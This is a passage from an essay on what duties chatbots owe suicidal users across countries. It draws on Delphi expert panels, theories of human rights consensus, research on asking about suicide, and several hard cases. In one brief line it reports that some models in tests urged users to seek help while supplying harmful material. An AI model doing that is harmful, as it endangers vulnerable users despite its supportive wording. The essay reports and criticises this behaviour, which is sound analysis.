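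### Same words, same outcome or same procedure

The simplest baseline would be one approved message, translated for every country, which an inspector could check quickly. But each country would need a different phone number, and even a careful translation can confuse people, as "feeling weakness in your heart" did in Myanmar. A user who gets the same message three times in one night may also conclude that nobody is listening.

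A baseline could instead set an outcome, such as the user being alive and safe the next morning. Nearly everyone wants that, but an operator rarely learns what happens after a conversation. Setting only an outcome also doesn't limit how the operator pursues it. An operator that cared only about survival could call the police in Lagos, or a user's violent father, whenever it guessed that the call would slightly improve the user's chances.

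Every country could instead follow the same procedure to work out its own reply. Researchers already do this for human helpers. Mental Health First Aid, a training course for the public that began in Australia, bases its advice on Delphi studies, in which experts rate statements separately, see how the group voted, and vote again on the doubtful ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines*, put 141 statements from the English-language guidelines on suicide to 56 people in Shanghai, Beijing and Jiangsu. A statement went into the Chinese guidelines if at least 80% rated it essential or important. The translators had already changed "hospital emergency department" to the emergency department of a specialised mental health institute, to match the services available in China. Researchers ran similar studies for Sri Lanka (Chandrasiri, Fernando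 and colleagues, 2021), Brazil (Requena, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2022), and Argentina and Chile (Encina-Zúñiga, Rodante and colleagues, 2023, *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for suicide risk*).

A good procedure can still produce a bad or confused answer. In the Chinese study, 96.4% of panellists wanted helpers to ask permission before taking away anything the person might use for suicide, but in the next round 95.1% wanted helpers to take it away without permission. In a country that punishes attempted suicide, a panel might vote to call the police. So local panels need some limits that they can't overrule. The most plausible baseline makes a few acts compulsory everywhere and leaves the wording, the contacts and the manner to a local procedure.

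### Agreement without shared reasons

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes how people with opposing religious and moral doctrines can affirm the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. It contrasts this consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits everyone's interests. If Chinese regulators want chatbots to stop encouraging suicide because they fear unrest, and American companies want the same because they fear jury verdicts, their agreement is a *modus vivendi*.

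People from different moral traditions seem able to agree on helping a person in danger, even if they don't accept each other's reasons. The Confucian philosopher Mencius argued that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. Christians can cite the parable of the Good Samaritan, and utilitarians can point to the suffering that a rescue prevents.

Rawls was writing about the main institutions of constitutional democracies, so his theory doesn't directly justify a rule for a Chinese company's chatbot. *Overlapping consensus view of human rights* (Herr, 2022) extends the theory to human rights and includes "decent nonliberal peoples", Rawls's term for societies that aren't liberal but still deserve toleration. People will disagree about whether China's government qualifies.

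The philosopher Charles Taylor had already applied the idea across countries. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), he hopes for a world in which countries agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) gives his example of Buddhist reverence for life, which supports much the same conduct as Western humanism from a very different starting point.

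Taylor also warns that the language of rights has Western roots. "I have a right to life" claims more than "it is wrong to kill me", because a right belongs to its holder, who can in principle waive it and has a part in enforcing it. Suppose a suicidal user writes "stop giving me hotline numbers". If the referral is the user's right, the user has just waived it, but if it is the company's duty, the company may still have to give it. Taylor's approach would allow a common list of things a chatbot must do, and leave each country to decide whether to call them rights.

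*The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (Donnelly, 2007) offers the most practical scheme. Donnelly, a political scientist, thinks human rights are universal at the level of broad concepts, such as the right to life and security. Each concept has several defensible interpretations, and each interpretation can defensibly be carried out in many ways. For AI crisis responses, "help the user reach another person" would be a concept. One country might interpret "another person" as family and another as trained volunteers. Countries that shared an interpretation would still give users different phone numbers.

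Donnelly adds that outsiders should tolerate local departures less as they become more coercive. This would allow wide variation in referral but much less in notification or forced hospital admission.

### From acceptable to owed

The case for a baseline runs as follows:

1. The regimes and traditions examined so far accept its elements.
2. The elements help whether or not the user has a mental disorder.
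3. A chatbot can provide them without imposing a diagnosis.
4. So whoever runs a chatbot owes them to every user.

Law and professional opinion both offer support for the first premise. China, California and New York all want chatbots to direct suicidal users towards help. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* (Jorm, Ross and Colucci, 2018) compared eight expert panels from six Delphi studies, covering English-speaking countries, India, Japan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, and work with refugees and immigrants. All eight panels endorsed 18 actions, including taking every suicidal thought seriously, letting the person talk about their reasons for wanting to die, and asking about plans and past attempts. The panels' ratings of the individual actions correlated at 0.60 or higher, and agreement was weakest between English-speaking and Asian panels.

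Those studies didn't include China, but Lu's panel accepted all 141 English statements and added 11 of its own. This agreement is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the panellists were reacting to a list written elsewhere, and sensible-sounding advice is easy to approve. The correlations depend on which actions each panel favoured over others.

Popular and religious traditions agree less than the experts do. Lu and colleagues point out that Confucianism sometimes honours giving up one's life for a principle, and that many Chinese people consider suicide acceptable in cases such as incurable illness or an old age without family support. Many also call it selfish or a disgrace to the family, and there is a Chinese proverb that a human life is worth more than anything. So the first premise is true of the typical crisis but less certain in particular kinds of case.

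The second premise is the best supported. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans suggest that an obstacle or delay can save a person whatever the cause of the crisis.

The third premise is true, but leaving out a diagnosis isn't obviously more respectful outside the West. Jorm and colleagues found that experts in India and Sri Lanka were much more in favour than those in English-speaking countries of telling a suicidal person that such thoughts may come from a treatable disorder, because this may give hope. A baseline can leave whether to say this to local judgement.

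The conclusion still doesn't follow, because something can be popular, useful and harmless without anyone having a duty to provide it. The argument also needs the premise that those who invite people to confide in them have a duty to reduce a grave danger when they can do so with little burden to themselves. Mencius and the parable of the Good Samaritan both support this premise. It applies to the companies behind ChatGPT and Doubao, which know that some users will disclose suicidal thoughts. When a clinic runs a downloaded model, most of the duty passes to the clinic, though the developer still decides how the model behaves before anyone adapts it.

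### What belongs on the list

The rule against encouraging suicide or supplying the means is the easiest part of a universal baseline to defend. Chinese and American law both forbid encouragement, and the pesticide bans suggest that access to means matters a great deal. The rule also has to cover indirect help, because some models in Transluce's tests urged the user to seek support and supplied harmful material in the same reply.

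Evidence from trials also supports reducing isolation. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 605 people who had survived a suicide attempt. Those whom staff telephoned a month later were less likely to make another attempt over 13 months than those who got no call. The caller was a person, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot's company helps. The duty should therefore be to help the user reach at least one safe person, not merely to keep the user talking to the app.

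That person need not be a relative. The Chinese panel added questions about whom the user lives with and which relatives or friends they trust, and the answers will sometimes show that the problem is at home. The panel also thought that helpers should let the person in crisis have some time alone in a safe place, so "reduce isolation" shouldn't mean that someone must be with them at all times.

The 18 shared actions don't include referral to professionals. Jorm and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires didn't consistently ask about it and that some countries have few professionals to refer to. The list does say that a safety plan should include someone the person can contact at any hour, such as a helpline, a professional or a family member. A universal baseline can still require AI models to name help that the user can reach from where they are. A correct phone number for the wrong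 country doesn't meet that requirement, nor does a clinic three hours away with no appointments until next month.

Being truthful with users about who may be told has weaker legal support. California's new law requires operators to tell a child about any alert to a parent, while China's companion rules don't require a warning. But all eight expert panels agreed that helpers should involve the suicidal person in decisions about who else knows. A company that promises privacy and then calls the user's mother has deceived the user into confiding, and other users will learn of it.

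A warning may make some people hide their plans, which is a reason to debate when to give it, but not a reason to lie to someone who asks, "Will you tell anyone?"

### Asking about suicide

The duty to ask directly about suicide depends on the claim that asking does not induce thoughts of self-harm, which many people doubt. In one survey that Dazzi and colleagues cite, a third of 103 family doctors in England believed that questions about suicidal behaviour could induce such thoughts.

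Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from 2001 to 2013 and found none in which asking people about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts. In one, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide, while 1,170 others answered a questionnaire without those questions. Two days later, the students asked about suicide were no more distressed than the others.

Later reviews also found no detectable harm from asking people about suicide. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* covered 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal thoughts (0.13 standard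 deviations) after people encountered questions or other material about suicide. This was a before-and-after change, and people who feel very bad at the start of a study often improve anyway, so it is safer to conclude that asking does no detectable harm than that it helps.

Averages can hide people who react badly. Dazzi and colleagues describe interviews with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Afterwards, 57% felt better and 22% felt worse, mostly because the interview had reminded them of their difficulties. In *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?*, Law, Furr and colleagues randomly assigned 282 adults to different schedules of questions. They found little evidence of harm, though a few effects reached or approached statistical significance.

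*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a participant will decide on suicide after such a study. This is true, and it matters more for chatbots because so many people use them. Even if none of the 1,172 students had come to harm, a trial of that size couldn't rule out a harm that affects one person in 390. A harm at that rate would affect about 3,000 of the 1.2 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT each week.

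But at the same scale, not asking could also miss many people. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* notes that people often don't volunteer suicidal thoughts, and found that a language-based assessment worked significantly better once it included an explicit question about them. No review has detected the possible harm from asking, so it is a poor reason to miss people who would disclose these thoughts only if asked.

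The evidence comes from the United States and Britain. The high-school trial took place in New York State. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* reports a randomised trial in London general practices, where screening people with signs of depression didn't appear to make them feel that life was not worth living. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study of 192 children in Missouri, 79% of them White. The children answered questions about suicide every week or month for a year, with no sign that this increased suicidal thoughts. None of these studies took place in China, and none used a chatbot to ask the questions, though the Missouri children answered them online.

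The evidence for other countries is mostly expert opinion. The panels in India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka all endorsed asking directly about suicidal thoughts and using the word "suicide". Asking directly isn't among the 18 actions that all eight panels endorsed, because at least one panel either didn't endorse it or never rated it. The Chinese panel accepted a statement that helpers who feel unable to ask should find somebody who can, but only on the second vote.

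There is no particular reason to expect that asking someone about suicide would be dangerous in China if it is safe in the United States. How bluntly to ask may reasonably vary, however. Experts in Japan were less willing to endorse actions that brought the helper closer to the person, so a Japanese model might reasonably take an extra sentence before asking.

A user's denial of suicidal thoughts is weak reassurance. Neuroscience News' *Suicide Can't Be Predicted by Asking About Suicidal Thoughts* reports that 80% of the patients outside psychiatric care who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts when a family doctor asked. After a user says no, a model should therefore keep watching for signs of risk and still offer help with whatever prompted the question.

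### Four hard cases

Suppose a man in Oregon with terminal cancer tells a chatbot that he wants to die before the pain gets worse. Since 1997, Oregon has allowed an adult with less than six months to live to ask a doctor for help to die. If the chatbot answered only with a crisis line, it would be treating a lawful medical request as an emergency. The chatbot can explain the legal procedure and refer him to his doctor without encouraging him or supplying anything. It should also ask what he fears most, because someone might be able to relieve untreated pain or the belief that he is a burden.

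A woman in Chengdu with the same illness has no such procedure, because no doctor there may lawfully assist a suicide, even though many Chinese people find suicide acceptable in incurable illness. A model that matched local attitudes would be most permissive where the patient has the fewest safeguards. Under the baseline, the model should ask about her wish to die, keep her connected to someone, and help her find pain relief and palliative care. Decent people disagree about whether it should also describe the law in other countries, and about whether a settled wish to die in terminal illness is a crisis at all.

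All eight expert panels thought that a suicidal person must be able to talk about their reasons for wanting to die. Those reasons may include things the authorities would prefer not to hear. Suppose a worker's employer has withheld a year's wages, his posts about it keep disappearing, and he tells a chatbot that he sees no point in living. A filter that changes the subject whenever he mentions the local government breaches the baseline, even if the reply is kind and includes a crisis line.

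The model need not join his protest, but it must not tell him that his grievance is a symptom of mental illness. Donnelly observes that appeals to international human rights are unlikely to move officials in much of rural China and often backfire, so lecturing him on his rights could make things worse. The model might refer him to China's legal advice line, 12348, as well as the crisis line.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, which sets out how doctors should treat hunger strikers, says that most don't wish to die but some will risk death to achieve their aims. It tells doctors to see the striker in private, check that nobody is forcing them to fast, and never force-feed a competent person who refuses. A chatbot can likewise ask whether the striker wants to die and whether anyone is pressing them to continue, then urge them to see a doctor they trust.

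The model may help the striker write down their demands, but it shouldn't praise them for continuing the strike. Telling the authorities could hand the striker to the people they are protesting against, so this is one of the worst cases for automatic notification.

A model should not assume that a widow who hears her dead husband's voice is ill. In 1971 the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees reported that nearly half of 293 widowed people had sensed, seen, heard or felt their dead spouse, and that for most of them it was no sign of illness. If the voice reminds her to lock the door, the model can say that many bereaved people have such experiences and ask about her husband. It should ask about suicide at once if the voice tells her to join him.

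Neither answer requires the model to say whether the voice is a hallucination or is really him. Families who leave offerings at a grave may find it natural to talk about what the dead want, while others may find it alarming. The model can follow the user's lead unless she begins to obey the voice in ways that endanger her, because following her then would reinforce the danger.

The table sorts the results.

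| | Same everywhere | Settled locally | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and means | Never encourage suicide or help with the means | How to explain a lawful assisted death | Whether a settled wish to die in terminal illness is a crisis |
| Asking | Ask about suicide and hear the user's reasons | How bluntly to ask; whether to mention a treatable disorder | How often to ask again after a "no" |
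| Isolation | Help the user reach at least one safe person | Whether to try a relative, friend, neighbour or volunteer first | Whether the chatbot's own company counts |
| Outside help | Name help that the user can reach | Which line, clinic or legal office | How long to keep offering it after a refusal |
| Disclosure | Never mislead the user about who may be told | Who the contact is | Whether to give a warning before asking; when to notify against the user's will |

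### Whose agreement counts

States can agree on a rule that their citizens never discussed. By May 2006, the six main human rights treaties had an average of 166 member states, but signing a treaty is easy. Carnegie Council reports that Donald Emmerson, who took part in the workshop that discussed Taylor's paper, warned that authoritarian states leave little room for people to reach an unforced consensus. *The Non-Modularity of Moral Knowledge* (Tobin, 2005) uses an Islamic example to argue that people who endorse the same list of rights may not agree in any meaningful way. Two governments could both endorse "take suicidal statements seriously" when one means that a helper should listen and the other means that somebody should call the police.

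Specific acts reduce this problem, because "name help the user can reach" leaves less room for differing interpretations than "respect life". The expert panels also come closer than governments to representing individual people, but not close enough. Of the 56 Chinese panellists, 54 had been to university and only five had been suicidal or had cared for someone who was. None came from the poorer rural regions, where suicide rates are higher. In the American survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the people at greatest risk were nearly indifferent between a referral and more conversation. A panel of people who had survived a crisis might therefore keep the duty to name help but call for far less insistence on it.

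Agreement also matters less than this objection implies. *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a reply to Donnelly, questions the common belief that the case for human rights would be badly weakened if they were not universal. Slavery was wrong even when most governments allowed it. Likewise, a chatbot should not urge a user to die even if the user's neighbours would. Broad agreement makes a baseline easier to adopt and gives some evidence that it isn't one culture's prejudice, but the duty rests on the danger to the user and the small burden of helping.

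### How much a short list protects

The five duties don't require anyone to pay the worker's wages or build a clinic. They also take effect late, when somebody may already have spent months growing dependent on a companion app. A company could treat them as all it owes and drop better practices that cost more.

Many products don't yet meet even this standard, including the companion apps that rarely refer users to a crisis service and the chatbots that gave American phone numbers in London. The baseline would also forbid silencing the worker's grievance, which no Chinese rule does. A longer list would protect more people in theory, but each addition would reduce support for it, particularly if the additions included notification or forced treatment.

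### Who would write it and enforce it

WHO has already written something close to a universal baseline. Its Mental Health Gap Action Programme guide, for health workers without specialist training, advises them to ask about self-harm and assures them that asking doesn't provoke it. It also advises them to remove the means of self-harm, stay with a person in immediate danger, involve people who can support that person, and keep in touch afterwards. Mental disorder is one of several things to check for, along with chronic pain and acute emotional distress. But the guide is written for health workers, doesn't cover what an app should disclose, and isn't binding.

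The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, binds the states that ratify it. Under Article 14, a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty, and Article 25 calls for health care based on free and informed consent. China ratified the convention in 2008. The United States signed it in 2009, but the Senate has not approved it.

Agreement on the text of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has not produced agreement on involuntary psychiatric care. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets Article 14 as ruling out forced psychiatric admission, even for people who are a danger to themselves. Australia declared on ratification that compulsory treatment remains permissible as a last resort, and China's Mental Health Law still lets a guardian consent to confinement. A universal ban on involuntary care is therefore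 disputed. The convention also may not cover many suicidal users, who have no long-term condition and so may not count as disabled.

An international body could write the five duties, and local panels that include people who have been suicidal could settle the rest. Jorm and colleagues say separate guidelines for every cultural group would be ideal but too expensive, and suggest broad guidelines with local additions. That approach would suit chatbots too. Enforcement would fall mainly to national governments, as Donnelly says it does for human rights generally. A regulator in California or Beijing could then test each product in the languages its users speak.

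A government that benefits from silence about unpaid wages won't enforce the worker's right to mention them, and no outside body can make it. A developer can't supervise everyone who downloads its model either. In Nairobi, the clinic's staff would probably have to do the first check. They could write to the model in Swahili as a suicidal patient might, then check whether its replies include a question about suicide, whom they suggest contacting, and whether the number they give reaches anyone in Kenya.
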